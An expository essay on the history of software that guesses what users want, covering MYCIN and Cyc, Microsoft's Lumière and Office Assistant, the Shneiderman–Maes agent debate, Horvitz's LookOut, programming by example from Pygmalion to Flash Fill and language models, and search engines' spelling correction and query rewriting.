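MYCIN could also give dangerous advice about a case it was not built for. If a doctor reported cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines, it recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) pointed out that this would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of cholera long before then. McCarthy called such programs "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond what their designers had planned for and usually could not recognize their own limits.

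MYCIN could not recognize a case outside its field because all it did was gather evidence about a fixed list of 120 organisms. The list did not include the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, which doctors came to understand only after MYCIN was finished. If a doctor typed in the bacterium's name, MYCIN replied "unrecognized response". If the doctor didn't suspect the disease and entered only symptoms and test results, MYCIN could explain them only by organisms on its list. Its rules also had no terms for death or doctors, so they could not account for the chance that a patient might die before the treatment worked.

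McCarthy also told MYCIN that a sample of amniotic fluid, which surrounds a fetus in the womb, came from a male patient. MYCIN accepted this. It had a rule that male patients are not pregnant, but no rule that amniotic fluid comes from pregnant women. Adding the missing rule would be easy, but people can produce such absurdities much faster than programmers can think of them.

The evidence that brittleness kept MYCIN out of hospitals is weak. McCarthy himself thought that a physician would know to treat the diarrhoea, and that MYCIN did reasonably well as long as its user supplied the common sense. Its builders gave practical reasons for why it wasn't used. Doctors had to type answers to 50 or 60 questions in each consultation, and could not volunteer an important fact before MYCIN asked for it. The computers that ran Interlisp were also too expensive for such a narrow purpose. The team stopped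 work on MYCIN's medical rules in 1978 without testing it on a ward. Brittleness matters more in programs for the general public, whose users may not know enough to notice a bad answer.

### Writing down common sense

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist who had left Stanford for a research consortium in Austin, Texas, thought the solution was to give computers the missing knowledge. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd argued in *CYC* (1985) that people cope with surprises by falling back on increasingly general knowledge. Some of this knowledge is in encyclopedias, and the rest is what their writers assume readers already know, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. Lenat's team planned to enter both kinds into Cyc by hand over about ten years.

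The team expected the work to get easier as Cyc grew, because a new entry would often resemble an old one that they could copy and edit. Cyc would help by drawing analogies. For example, if it had matched bacteria with enemy soldiers and drugs with weapons, and had a military rule about using infiltrators, it could suggest that the team write a corresponding medical rule.

But each entry required someone to decide what an ordinary sentence meant. Working from an article about grebes, a kind of water bird, Lenat and colleagues found six possible meanings in the statement that grebes have small wings. The wings might be short in centimetres, for example, or short compared with those of other water birds. The article meant that grebes have smaller wings for their body size than other water birds do. A person reading it would hardly notice the ambiguity, but Cyc needed a separate relation for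 each meaning to draw the right conclusions.

Lenat (1995) wrote that he and Mary Shepherd had begun Cyc in 1984 "knowing we had little chance of success, but seeing no alternative". They hoped that by the mid-1990s it would have enough knowledge to gather more through reading and machine learning. These methods did not replace the manual work as planned. Eighteen years after Lenat left academia, Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* still described the project as a gamble and reported his view that computers understood less about the world than a ten-year-old.

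An article in Cognitive World defends Cyc's approach. It puts Cyc's size at 15 million pieces of knowledge, against 70 billion for Google's search engine, but argues that the comparison is misleading because most of Cyc's entries are general, such as "If you own something, you own all its parts." This is a fair point, since that one rule replaces countless facts about particular owners. But the rule has exceptions. Someone can own an electric car and lease its battery, and a program that must handle this case needs another entry.

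Cyc had practical uses. Lenat's company, Cycorp, worked with the Cleveland Clinic to build a system that turned medical researchers' English questions into database queries, using common sense to discard nonsensical readings. Many database interfaces of the 1980s had failed at this. But Cyc did not become a general source of common sense that other programmers could add to their own software, which was needed to cure brittleness.

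### What the railway clerk worked out

Even a program with plenty of common sense would have to work out what a particular person wanted. James Allen and Raymond Perrault studied this in *Analyzing Intention in Utterances* (1980), using the example of a railway station clerk. A traveller asks, "When does the Montreal train leave?" and the clerk replies, "3:15 at gate 7," giving the gate although the traveller asked only for the time.

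Allen and Perrault wrote a program that could arrive at such answers by *plan recognition*, which means inferring a person's goal from what they say or do. The program assumed that people at the station wanted either to board a train or to meet one. Its reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. The traveller wants to know when the train leaves.
2. People who are boarding a train need its departure time, while people meeting a train need its arrival time. The traveller is therefore probably boarding.
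3. To board, the traveller has to be at the right gate at that time.
4. The traveller may not know the gate, so the clerk should mention it.

The same reasoning also handled sentence fragments. If someone says only "The 3:15 train to Windsor?", no verb shows what they want to know. But people board a train *to* Windsor here, and the traveller already knows the time, so they most likely want to know the gate. A correction program like DWIM would find nothing misspelled in the fragment, and a program that took the input literally could only reject it.

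This worked because the program had only two goals to choose between, and Allen and Perrault had spelled out what each required. The general method would carry over to a hotel desk, but somebody would have to write down what a guest may want to do, such as check in, leave luggage or complain about a noise, along with the steps for each. Like MYCIN's list of organisms, the plans covered only what somebody had entered by hand, so even at the station the program had no plan for a traveller trying to recover a lost umbrella. Adding more plans also made guessing harder, since a short question could then fit several of them.

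### Watching people use a spreadsheet

Allen and Perrault's system had a traveller's question to work from. In 1993, researchers at Microsoft began the Lumière project, which tried to infer from mouse and keyboard activity what users of the Excel spreadsheet needed.

Horvitz, Breese and colleagues first tested whether people could work out what a user needed by watching the user's screen. *The Lumière Project* (1998) describes how volunteers worked on spreadsheet tasks with what they believed was an experimental help system. The help came from Excel experts in another room, who could see the volunteers' screens but had not been told the tasks.

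The experts could often work out what someone was trying to do, but they were usually unsure, and sometimes understood only after a long period of confusion. Bad advice did harm because volunteers took it seriously and tried whatever feature the expert had mentioned. The expert saw this, concluded that the guess had been right, and gave more advice in the same direction. With practice, the experts learned to say less and to begin with "if you are trying to...".

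The study also showed that people who needed help wandered through menus, stopped suddenly after a burst of work, or undid what they had just done. The researchers put these clues into a *Bayesian network*, a set of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities for how each variable depends on the ones that point to it. In one small part of the network, needing help makes both a pause and a search through several menus more likely. Being distracted also makes a pause more likely, so a pause alone is weak evidence that someone needs help.

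Some invented figures show how the clues combine. Suppose users want help 10% of the time. When they want help, they pause 60% of the time and search the menus 50% of the time. When they don't, they pause 20% of the time and search the menus 5% of the time. A pause triples the odds that the user wants help (60/20), from 1:9 to 1:3, which is a probability of 25%. If the two clues are independent apart from their link to wanting help, a menu search multiplies the odds by another 10 (50/5) and raises the probability to 77%.

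Clues counted for less as they aged, and the experts could give a clue a half-life, measured in the number of actions the user had taken since. The prototype covered about 40 kinds of problem. It recorded which tasks the user had mastered, and combined evidence from the user's actions with the words in any question the user typed. It displayed unrequested help in a small window only when the probability that the user wanted it passed a threshold, which the user could adjust with a "volume control". If the user ignored the window, it showed a brief apology and closed, and did not reappear until the most likely topics had changed.

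### The Assistant that Microsoft shipped

In January 1997 a descendant of this prototype reached the public as the Office Assistant in Microsoft Office 97. Its default character was an animated paper clip called Clippit, better known as Clippy. Horvitz and colleagues list what had changed:

| | Lumière prototype for Excel | Office Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Range | About 40 problems | Up to thousands of goals in each program |
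| User's skill | Kept a lasting record | Ignored it |
| Evidence from actions | Combinations of events over time | A few simple, recent actions |
| Typed questions | Combined with recent actions | Treated separately |
| Unrequested help | When the user probably wanted it | Did not use this estimate |

The last row is surprising because people remember the Assistant mainly for interrupting them. Typing "Dear" at the top of a page could bring up the paper clip with a message that it looked like they were writing a letter. According to Horvitz and colleagues, the results of the Bayesian reasoning appeared only when the user asked for help, so that message must have come from a simpler trigger.

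Users complained that the Assistant broke their concentration and repeated offers they had already turned down. It treated people who had written hundreds of letters like beginners because it had no record of their skill. Many found the character irritating. Microsoft switched it off by default in Office XP in 2001, made fun of it in the advertising, and left it out of Office 2007.

Microsoft probably made the Assistant worse by dropping Lumière's profile and threshold, but the study with hidden experts suggests that the full version would have had trouble too. The experts knew Excel thoroughly and could see the screen, and they still distracted the volunteers with wrong guesses.

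### Looking for yourself or sending an agent

The month Office 97 came out, Shneiderman and Maes held the first of their two public debates about whether software should guess and act for its users. Shneiderman argued for visible tools by pointing to what people could do with them. His group's FilmFinder displayed 1,500 films as dots, arranged by year and popularity. The display changed within a tenth of a second when the user moved a slider to exclude long films or clicked a button to see only dramas.

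His best example came from a later version that showed the records of 4,700 young offenders in Maryland. Each dot showed how long one offender had waited for a decision about treatment, which was supposed to take no more than 25 days. Some dots formed odd lines, which the researchers first took for a bug. When they clicked on the dots, they found young people from one county who had all come in on the same day on drug charges, after a series of raids. Nobody had set out to look for raids, so an agent that inferred its users' goals would have had no such goal to infer, but the display helped people discover what they wanted to ask.

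Maes's strongest examples were jobs that people would never get round to, however good their tools. An agent called Letizia read ahead through the links on a web page and pointed out anything that matched the user's interests. A scuba diver visiting an entertainment site, for example, might learn that it had pages about diving in Florida. Another, Kasbah, bought and sold second-hand goods. Someone could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9, and hold out for most of two months. Without it, even a seller with a clear display of the market would have had to do the haggling.

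Letizia guessed what its users wanted, while Kasbah's users stated their terms and delegated only the work. The debate tended to blur this difference, but Shneiderman's objection to unpredictable software applies mostly to agents that guess. A Kasbah seller who sets a minimum price of $9 can predict that the agent won't sell for less.

Shneiderman and Maes also agreed that agents didn't need faces. Shneiderman cited Microsoft Bob, an earlier program with cartoon helpers, as a failure, and Maes said that the most successful agents so far were nearly invisible. Maes suggested adding an agent to FilmFinder to highlight films the user might like. She chose to work on problems where mistakes did little harm, such as recommending an uninteresting web page. Shneiderman pointed out that operators of aircraft and nuclear reactors switch off automation when they can't predict what it will do.

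Shneiderman and Maes still disagreed about how much people want to do for themselves. Shneiderman stressed pride in the result, but Maes thought that people sometimes wanted to sit on the sofa and have a film suggested to them. The unease of people who tried Eager, a program that offered to finish their repetitive tasks, is evidence for Shneiderman's view, though unease with one program doesn't show that people dislike delegating in general.

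Maes and Shneiderman also differed over responsibility. Maes held that people should answer for their agents, and saw no reason to treat agents differently from other software. During the second debate, Maes cited Shneiderman's autofocus camera as an agent he was happy with. A colleague was taking pictures with it at the time, and almost all of them came out blurred because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining the camera, the colleague for using it wrongly, and perhaps the manufacturer for giving no warning. Maes was right that ordinary products raise the same problem, but a camera that makes decisions for its user makes it harder to say who is responsible for a bad picture.

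### Act, ask or do nothing

Eric Horvitz, who had led the work on Lumière, thought researchers should combine the two approaches instead of choosing between them. His 1999 paper on the subject describes LookOut, which read a user's email and tried to tell whether the user would want to schedule a meeting. It could open the calendar with the details filled in, ask the user first, or do nothing. A 2026 university lecture by Mutlu still presents the paper as the foundation for designing software that acts without being asked.

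Horvitz's rule is to estimate the average value of each option and choose the highest. If p is the probability that the user wants the service, the value of an option is

p × (its value if wanted) + (1 − p) × (its value if unwanted).

The paper contains no worked figures, so suppose opening the right appointment saves the user 20 seconds and opening an unwanted one wastes 10. Answering a question takes 3 seconds, after which the program does the right thing. If p is the probability that the user wants the appointment, acting gains 20p − 10(1 − p) seconds compared with doing nothing, and asking gains 20p − 3.

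| Probability that the user wants an appointment | Act | Ask | Do nothing | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −7 | −1 | 0 | Do nothing |
| 50% | 5 | 7 | 0 | Ask |
| 90% | 17 | 15 | 0 | Act |

Asking is better than doing nothing when 20p is more than 3, which means p is above 15%. Acting is better than asking when the expected waste from a wrong action, 10(1 − p), is less than the 3 seconds a question always takes, which means p is above 70%. If the program could only act or do nothing, it would act whenever p was above 33%. The option of asking therefore replaces acting when p is between 33% and 70%, and doing nothing when p is between 15% and 33%.

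The thresholds depend on how much time an unwanted window or a question takes from the user. If the user is concentrating and an unwanted window wastes 60 seconds, LookOut should ask before acting unless its confidence is at least 95%. If the question itself takes 8 seconds, perhaps because an animated character has to appear and speak, asking is never the best option, so the program should do nothing below 33% confidence and act above it.

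Much of LookOut's design was meant to make wrong guesses less disruptive. When it couldn't identify a time for a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. It waited longer before offering help with long messages, because users took longer to read them. In its speaking mode, it gave people more time if they said "hmmm" and left if they said "go away". Users could also set the two thresholds themselves, without putting a value on each outcome.

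The rule still depends on a good estimate of p. LookOut got its estimate from a statistical classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, and it could keep learning from the user's actions. The classifier was a more practical source than MYCIN's interviews with experts, but it predicted only whether the user wanted the calendar.

If the classifier is overconfident, following the rule can make the program act when it shouldn't. Suppose the classifier gives a 97% probability that the user wants an appointment, for a type of message where users want one only half the time. If a wrong window wastes 10 seconds, acting saves an average of 5 seconds per message, while asking would save 7. If it wastes 60 seconds, acting loses an average of 20 seconds per message.

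## Inferring a program from examples and demonstrations, 1975 to 2026

LookOut only had to infer whether someone wanted a calendar, but in *programming by example*, a computer infers a whole program from sample inputs and outputs, or from actions that a user demonstrates. This appeals to people who can't program but can do a task once by hand. Halbert (1984), in *Programming by Example*, summed up the simplest version as "Do What I Did", in which the computer records and replays the user's actions. But users rarely want an exact repeat. Someone who has reformatted one address wants all the others reformatted in the same way, so the computer has to work out how the change applies to them.

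A few examples almost never settle this. Halbert's chapter *SmallStar* describes a folder that contains A.BAS, LETTER.TXT and A1.BAS. The user selects A.BAS and A1.BAS and deletes them. At least three rules fit, and they have different effects in another folder that contains B.BAS and ANSWERS.TXT:

| Rule: delete files whose names... | B.BAS | ANSWERS.TXT |
|---|---|---|
| end in .BAS | Deleted | Kept |
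| start with A and end in .BAS | Kept | Kept |
| start with A | Kept | Deleted |

A user who points at the files to delete, instead of typing "delete *.BAS", doesn't state the rule they have in mind. All three rules predict the demonstrated deletions equally well, so by Bayes' theorem the choice between them depends entirely on their prior probabilities.

### Recording without guessing

The earliest systems left this choice to the user. David Canfield Smith completed Pygmalion, a visual programming system, in 1975. His retrospective chapter *Pygmalion* shows how to define the factorial, the same function that DWIM repaired in Interlisp's manual. The programmer picked a number such as 6 and worked out its factorial by dragging numbers between icons, while Pygmalion recorded each step. The programmer also had to add a test for whether the number was 1, which was obvious for the example but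 necessary in the finished program. When Pygmalion reached a case without instructions, it stopped and prompted the programmer for them.

Halbert built SmallStar between 1980 and 1984 as a simulation of Xerox's Star office computer. If a user recorded moving a document called "Treaty" out of a folder, SmallStar by default identified the document by its name. A user who had meant the first document in the folder, or every document, could change this on a form afterwards. An earlier version had required users to specify which they meant during recording, which distracted them. People who tried SmallStar found the forms easy to understand, but could choose only from the descriptions Halbert had thought of.

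In *Demonstrational Interfaces*, Myers pointed out that a system that guesses can do the wrong thing even when its user has made no mistake. He defended guessing anyway, because software had become too complicated for users to specify everything. He also acknowledged that giving examples is sometimes the harder way to specify something. To show that a click should reverse a setting, a user has to demonstrate it twice, once with the setting on and once with it off, whereas picking "toggle" from a menu would be quicker.

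### Eager and its green highlights

*Eager* (Cypher, 1991) describes a program that did guess. Eager ran alongside HyperCard, Apple's software for making stacks of on-screen cards, and monitored users' actions for repetition. Users never had to tell it they were giving an example, and it never asked them a question.

Suppose someone has a stack of messages, one per card, and is copying their subjects into a list:

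1. The user copies "Trial info", the second and third words of the first line on card 2, and pastes it into the list.
2. The user copies "Some more good ideas", the second to fifth words of the first line on card 3. Eager searches the earlier actions for a similar one and finds the first copy. Both are copy commands, the card number has gone up by one, and both selections run from the second word to the last.
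3. Eager takes the second copy as the start of a loop's second round. The first round is everything from the first copy up to that point.
4. Eager compares each new action with the corresponding action in the first round. If every pair fits a pattern, its icon appears.
5. Eager highlights in green whatever it expects the user to select next. If the user does something else, Eager revises its program. Once the user trusts the predictions, a click on the icon makes Eager finish the task.

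Eager allowed for small variations in the user's actions. It could treat the positions 50, 72 and 91 as steps of 20, give or take 2, and it ignored differences in how the user moved from card to card. The user could also check its guesses in almost no time, being about to do the next step anyway.

Seven people who knew nothing about Eager each attempted three repetitive tasks. They performed 17 of the 21 tasks correctly, and Eager detected the pattern in all 17, even when people changed their method halfway through. Three people clicked the icon as soon as it appeared, three did several more steps first, and one did everything by hand.

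But all seven were uncomfortable giving up control when Eager took over, though the person who never clicked the icon was presumably reacting to the prospect of it. Cypher made Eager save a copy of any stack it was about to change, and added a mode in which it paused for approval before each action. Eager had also sometimes offered help too early, so it now waited for two complete rounds, or three if the pattern was very simple. Its icon, a man in a chair who clapped when Eager predicted correctly, had puzzled some people, so Cypher replaced him with a cat. Cypher planned further studies to see whether the changes worked.

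The saved copy made mistakes easier to reverse, but users still couldn't see how far Eager would go. Highlighting shows only the next action, and a program that will empty one folder may highlight the same file as one that will empty the whole disk. Cypher limited the danger by making Eager stop at the end of the smallest structure it was working through, such as the last card in a stack. The three people who clicked immediately hadn't used the highlighting to check even the next action.

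### Ten million ways to write "Mr. Roger"

Microsoft brought programming by example to a mass market with Flash Fill, a feature of Excel 2013 that fills a column of text after the user types an example or two. Its inventor, Sumit Gulwani, had studied online forums where Excel users asked experts for help, usually by giving examples. These exchanges could take days. Gulwani's *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* describes a user who wanted to extract numbers such as 865-000-0000 from untidy lines of text. The expert's first program took the 12 characters after a "]", but another line had no "]". The second looked for the first hyphen, but in a third line the first hyphen was in "GEDA-MARY". The third program, which worked, looked for groups of three, three and four characters separated by hyphens.

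Flash Fill searches for a program in a small programming language designed for this purpose. Each program joins pieces of text that are either fixed or copied from between two positions in the input, such as the first and second commas. Programs can also use simple conditions and loops. Gulwani restricted the patterns that could describe a position, for example by excluding "either this or that", so that the computer could quickly list every pattern that fitted. His prototype took less than a tenth of a second per round on average.

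Singh and Gulwani, in *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example*, describe a user who had a column of first names and typed "Mr. Roger" next to "Roger". The "M" must be constant, because "Roger" contains no "m". But the "r" in "Mr." could be constant or a copy of either "r" in "Roger", with a change of case if it is the first. Flash Fill finds more than 1,000 ways to copy that letter and more than 10,000 ways to copy the name, which makes over ten million programs. Any program that copies the "r" goes wrong on the other names:

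| Where the "r" in "Mr." comes from | Simon | Benjamin | John |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Mr. Simon | Mr. Benjamin | Mr. John |
| First letter, in lower case | Ms. Simon | Mb. Benjamin | Mj. John |
| Last letter | Mn. Simon | Mn. Benjamin | Mn. John |
| Fifth letter from the end, in lower case | Ms. Simon | Mj. Benjamin | No result |

Flash Fill stores these programs together in a graph rather than one by one, as Gulwani, Harris and Singh (2012) explain in *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples*. It builds the graph from the output. "Mr. Roger" has nine characters, counting the space, and therefore ten positions, counting both ends. An arrow runs from each position to every later one, which makes 45 arrows, and each arrow carries a list of all the ways to produce the text between its ends. Any route from the first position to the last, with one entry chosen from each list along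 it, is a program that fits the example. There are 256 routes, one for each way of cutting nine characters into pieces, and the lists can offer several choices, so 45 lists can represent millions of programs. If the user gives a second example, Flash Fill builds another graph and keeps the programs that appear in both.

The system must then choose one program. Gulwani's first method preferred short, simple programs, but simplicity is a poor guide to what people want. In "Mr. Roger", the "r" in "Mr." should be a constant. But when a user turns "Mark Sipser" into "M.Sipser", the program should copy the "M" from the input, or it will turn "Louis Johnson" into "M.Johnson".

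Singh and Gulwani had the computer learn a ranking instead. They collected 175 tasks from the Excel team and help forums, with five examples each. During training, a program counted as correct if it fitted all of a task's examples, and as incorrect if it fitted only some. The algorithm adjusted the weights of various clues so that at least one correct program ranked above every incorrect one as often as possible. One clue was whether a piece of text had constants on both sides, as the "r" in "Mr." does. Another was how often people use a particular pattern, such as the common one of extracting the first capital letter.

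This reduced the average number of examples needed from 4.17 to 1.48. In one run with 123 test tasks, the learned ranking found a correct program from a single example for 91 of them (74%), while the simplicity ranking never did. The simplicity ranking used all five examples on 72 tasks, so its average would probably have been higher if more had been available.

One example was still not enough for about a quarter of the tasks, and a wrong program may get most rows right. Unlike Excel's date conversions, Flash Fill normally leaves the original column intact, but that helps only users who notice the error. John Walkenbach, who wrote popular books about Excel, warned that people could miss the exceptions unless they examined the results very carefully. Checking a long list could take more time than Flash Fill saved.

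### Showing the program or asking about its output

In *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, Mayer, Soares and colleagues tested two ways of making such errors easier to catch. One was to show people the inferred program. Microsoft had already tried this with a related feature for expert users, one of whom complained, "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am."

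Mayer and colleagues therefore translated the programs into English and let users replace any part with one of the next-best alternatives. They called this *program navigation*. Their other method, *conversational clarification*, ran the top-ranked program and several alternatives on the user's file, found the first place where the results differed, and asked the user which was right. If someone was extracting authors from a bibliography, for instance, it might ask whether to select "D. Richards" or "C. D. Richards". It then used the answer as another example.

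In a study, 29 people extracted data from three files. They used a basic version of the software for one file and a version with one of the two methods added for each of the others. Both methods reduced errors without slowing people down, though the improvement from program navigation fell just short of statistical significance. When each method was available, 27 people (93%) used clarification but only 13 (45%) used program navigation, and nine of those 13 did not report trying any of the alternatives. Mayer and colleagues suggest that program navigation may have helped just because people looked at the screen for longer. More than 50 other people gave up before finishing, so these figures cover only those patient enough to finish.

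People can recognize the right output more easily than they can check a program. Asking them to choose between outputs also discourages them from agreeing automatically. Peridot, a system Myers built in the 1980s for designing menus and scroll bars, asked users to confirm each inference. They tended to say yes every time because they assumed the computer knew what it was doing.

### What language models changed

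Flash Fill could not find a program outside its small language. According to *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (2025), language models have since let researchers infer programs in general-purpose languages such as Python. But *Programming by Examples Meets Historical Linguistics* (2025) reports that Li and Ellis found, in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* (2024), that models did poorly without extra training. They also found that this training helped only on tasks that resembled the training tasks.

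Zhang and Park (2025), in *PBE Meets LLM*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o examples of rearranged tables and ran the programs it wrote on new tables. GPT-4o scored about 80%, compared with 57% for an older solver called Foofah and 47% for Prose, from Gulwani's group at Microsoft. Each older solver was good at the kind of task its designers had in mind. Prose, for example, scored 95% on its own collection of tasks but less than 30% on each of the others. GPT-4o did fairly well on both kinds, and could use general knowledge that Foofah lacked, such as the fact that "ar" is the code for Arabic. Running Foofah first, and GPT-4o only when Foofah failed, raised the score to 86%.

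GPT-4o still had trouble with ambiguous examples. One example had four amounts in rows numbered 1 to 4, and the desired output listed the amounts side by side. GPT-4o wrote a program that used each row's number as the amount's position in the list. The program worked on the example but crashed on a new table whose rows were numbered 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9. In another task, GPT-4o interpreted "65" in an author's date of death as 2065. Newer models may well avoid both mistakes because they are better at predicting what people usually want. But they would still have to choose between the same programs, because the row numbers in the example could be either list positions or just labels.

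Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, worked on asking better questions. In their main example, Alice edits a photo to blur everyone's face but her own, and wants the same for the rest of her collection. Several rules fit the photo she edited. Their program, Socrates, describes an imaginary photo of three people and asks whose faces should stay clear. Alice is blonde and smiling, X is smiling and stands on the far left, and Y is blonde:

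| Rule that fits Alice's example | Faces left clear in the imaginary photo |
|---|---|
| Blur everyone except Alice | Alice |
| Blur people who aren't smiling | Alice and X |
| Blur people who aren't blonde | Alice and Y |
| Blur everyone except the person on the far left | X |

One multiple-choice question separates all four rules, and Alice doesn't have to edit another photo. To choose a question, Socrates looks for one that eliminates many programs whatever the answer. The share it is sure to eliminate is

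1 − (programs matching the commonest answer) / (all remaining programs).

If 100 programs split 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four answers, any answer eliminates at least 60 of them. Socrates also penalizes complicated questions. It uses formal logic to find the question and the answers, and a language model only to put them into plain English.

Socrates found the intended program in all 157 test tasks, while earlier methods found it in 76% to 86% of them. Most of the earlier methods' failures occurred because they compared programs on a fixed set of inputs, and programs that agree on all of those inputs can still differ on others. However, the test used a simulated user that answered every question correctly, and the candidates always included the intended program, which a real list might omit. In a separate study, 18 computer science students answered Socrates's questions 38% more accurately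 than questions that asked them to give the output for a given input.

Language models have also extended programming by example to rules that formal logic can't check. *ValiAssist* (2026) describes a system for instructors who review a language model's feedback on students' programs. When an instructor revises one comment, the revision shows what to change, but the system must infer which other students' comments need the same change. The inferred condition relies on a language model's judgment of each student's work, so ValiAssist can't test it symbolically. Instead, the instructor inspects the cases where the rule would apply and sees how widely it applies, which Eager's highlighting could not show.

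## How search engines guess what a query means, 1998 to 2026

Singh and Gulwani had to collect 175 tasks to teach Flash Fill which programs people usually want. Search engines gather this kind of evidence from all their users. When someone misspells a name, searches again with the right spelling and clicks on the third result, the search engine logs the mistake, the correction and a page that probably helped. Billions of such records replaced much of what the builders of LUNAR and MYCIN had written by hand.

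Google records which link a user clicks, how long the user hovers over it and how quickly the user returns to the results. The court findings in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* call these records the "raw material" that Google uses to improve search. Google trains one of its systems, Navboost, on 13 months of such data.

Wrong guesses also do little harm, because a page of results can cover several meanings. Someone who searches for "jaguar" can get results for both the car and the animal, and ignore the ones they don't want. If every result is wrong, they can try other words in a few seconds.

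### Why people search

Early search engines worked best for people who wanted to read about a subject. In 2002, Andrei Broder's *A taxonomy of web search* divided queries into three classes by intent. With a *navigational* query, such as "american airlines home", the user wants to reach a particular site. With an *informational* query, such as "normocytic anemia", the user wants to learn something. With a *transactional* query, the user wants to do something on the web, such as shop or download a file.

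The type of query affects which page should come first. Someone who types "haaretz", the name of an Israeli newspaper, probably wants its site, even if an article about the paper's history uses the name more often. Around 1995 to 1997, engines such as AltaVista ranked pages mainly by their own text. Google, which launched in 1998, was the first to rely mainly on the links between pages. The wording of links was especially useful for navigational queries like this one, because if thousands of links labelled "Haaretz" lead to one site, that site is probably the newspaper's.

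Broder estimated how common each intent was from a pop-up survey of AltaVista's users in 2001, with 3,190 valid replies, and from 400 queries in its log:

| Intent | Survey | Log |
|---|---|---|
| Navigational | 24.5% | 20% |
| Informational | about 39% | 48% |
| Transactional | about 36% | 30% |

Both columns are rough estimates, because only about one user in ten answered the survey and Broder said that inferring intent from a query was usually "a wild guess". But informational queries are below half in both, so an engine that treated every query as a request for information would often have misjudged what its users wanted.

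### Learning to spell from other people's searches

Cucerzan and Brill (2004), in *Spelling correction as an iterative process that exploits the collective knowledge*, estimated that 10% to 15% of queries contained errors. Checking queries against an ordinary dictionary was a poor way to find these errors. It would reject "shrek", a valid query, and accept "golf war" from someone looking for the Gulf War.

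Cucerzan and Brill, at Microsoft, instead used the log of past queries, supported by a dictionary. In one log, "albert einstein" appeared 4,834 times, "albert einstien" 525 times and "albert einstine" 149 times. The right spelling is usually the most common, but a program could not identify correct queries by setting a minimum frequency, because the misspelling "britny spears" was much more common than the correct "bayesian nets". Their program therefore looked for a more common query with a similar spelling.

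This is a *noisy channel* model, which assumes that the user had one query in mind and that typing may have turned it into another. The ranking rule is the one that Jurafsky and Martin applied to "acress", but the prior probabilities come from searches, and one candidate is that the user meant exactly what they typed. (Cucerzan and Brill used a measure of the distance between spellings in place of true probabilities of slips.) Here is how it might work for "golf war", with invented figures:

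| Intended query | Share of searches | Chance of typing "golf war" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| gulf war | 500 per million | 1% | 5.0 per million |
| golf war | 2 per million | 95% | 1.9 per million |

The probability that the user meant the Gulf War is 5.0/6.9, or about 72%. Suppose the query is "golf war 1991". If 10% of people looking for the Gulf War add the year, but only 0.1% of those looking for a golf war do, the odds rise a hundredfold and the probability reaches 99.6%.

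Some misspellings are too far from the right answer to correct in one step, so the program used other people's misspellings as intermediate steps. It changed "anol scwartegger" to "arnold schwartnegger", then to "arnold schwarznegger", and finally to "arnold schwarzenegger". Without limits, the program could also turn "log wood" into "dog food", so Cucerzan and Brill did not let it change two neighbouring dictionary words at once.

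Cucerzan and Brill tested the program on 1,044 random queries that two people had checked. Its output matched the annotators' corrections on 67% of the misspelled queries, but on only 53% without the log. It also suggested changes to 131 of the 864 correct queries, about 15%. The researchers thought a reasonable but unnecessary suggestion, such as "cowboy ropes" for "cowboy robes", did little harm. They were right about suggestions, which users can ignore, but an automatic replacement can do more harm.

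The annotators also had to guess what people meant, and they corrected "gogle" to "goggle" where the program suggested "google". So Cucerzan and Brill ran a second test on pairs of similar queries that the same person had typed in a row. The second query often showed what the person had meant by the first. They judged the program's responses on this set correct or reasonable 85.5% of the time.

### Dogs, puppies and hot dogs

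People also change correctly spelled words when a search fails. Jones, Rey and colleagues (2006), in *Generating Query Substitutions*, used such changes to rewrite queries at Yahoo, for example from "cat cancer" to "feline cancer". Their method worked roughly as follows:

1. Find two successive queries by the same user on the same day, such as "britney spears mp3s" and "britney spears lyrics". Split them into phrases and record that "mp3s" changed to "lyrics".
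2. Across all users, test whether people search for the second phrase more often after the first than they otherwise would. Keep only the pairs with very strong evidence. The usual 95% standard would let through one unrelated pair in 20, which is too many among millions of phrases.
3. When a new query arrives, replace the whole query or some of its phrases. This can turn "catholic baby names" into "christian baby names" even if nobody in the log made that change.

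The strongest replacements for "dog" included "dogs", "cat" and "puppy", along with the meaningless "80". A person who searches for dogs and then cats has probably changed the subject, so a log of rephrasings shows which words are related but not whether they mean the same thing. Human judges rated 55% of a sample of suggested replacements as highly relevant. A model trained on their ratings identified highly relevant replacements with 79% accuracy.

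Yahoo used these rewrites to match searches with advertisements, where a loose match can still be useful. Someone who searches for "ibm thinkpad" might buy a laptop bag. But the method also made bad errors, such as changing "jaguar xj6", a car, to "os x jaguar", a version of Apple's operating system.

Google had learned synonyms in a similar way. Amit Singhal, a Google search engineer quoted in *Not your father's PageRank*, recalled that people searched for "pictures of dogs" and then "pictures of puppies". The system also learned that boiling water was hot, so it treated "hot dog" as meaning "boiling puppy". According to an account quoted in *The Evolution Of A Search Engine* (Appel, 2010), Google fixed this in late 2002 by analysing which words appeared near each other. "Hot dog" tended to appear with "bread" and "mustard".

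By January 2010, synonyms affected 70% of Google searches, according to company figures in *More info about synonyms at Google* (Cutts, 2010). Google found one truly bad synonym for every 50 queries that synonyms significantly improved. The errors did not affect everyone equally. One reader replied that in searches for programming commands and error messages, synonyms crowded out pages with the exact text, and wanted a way to turn them off.

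### When "to" changes the question

Logs help less with queries that nobody has typed before, which make up 15% of Google's searches each day. Google's *How AI powers great search results* describes RankBrain, which the company introduced in 2015, as its first use of deep learning in search. RankBrain related a query's words to broader concepts. For the query "what's the title of the consumer at the highest level of a food chain", it could connect "consumer" with animals instead of shoppers, and find pages about apex predators that didn't use the user's wording.

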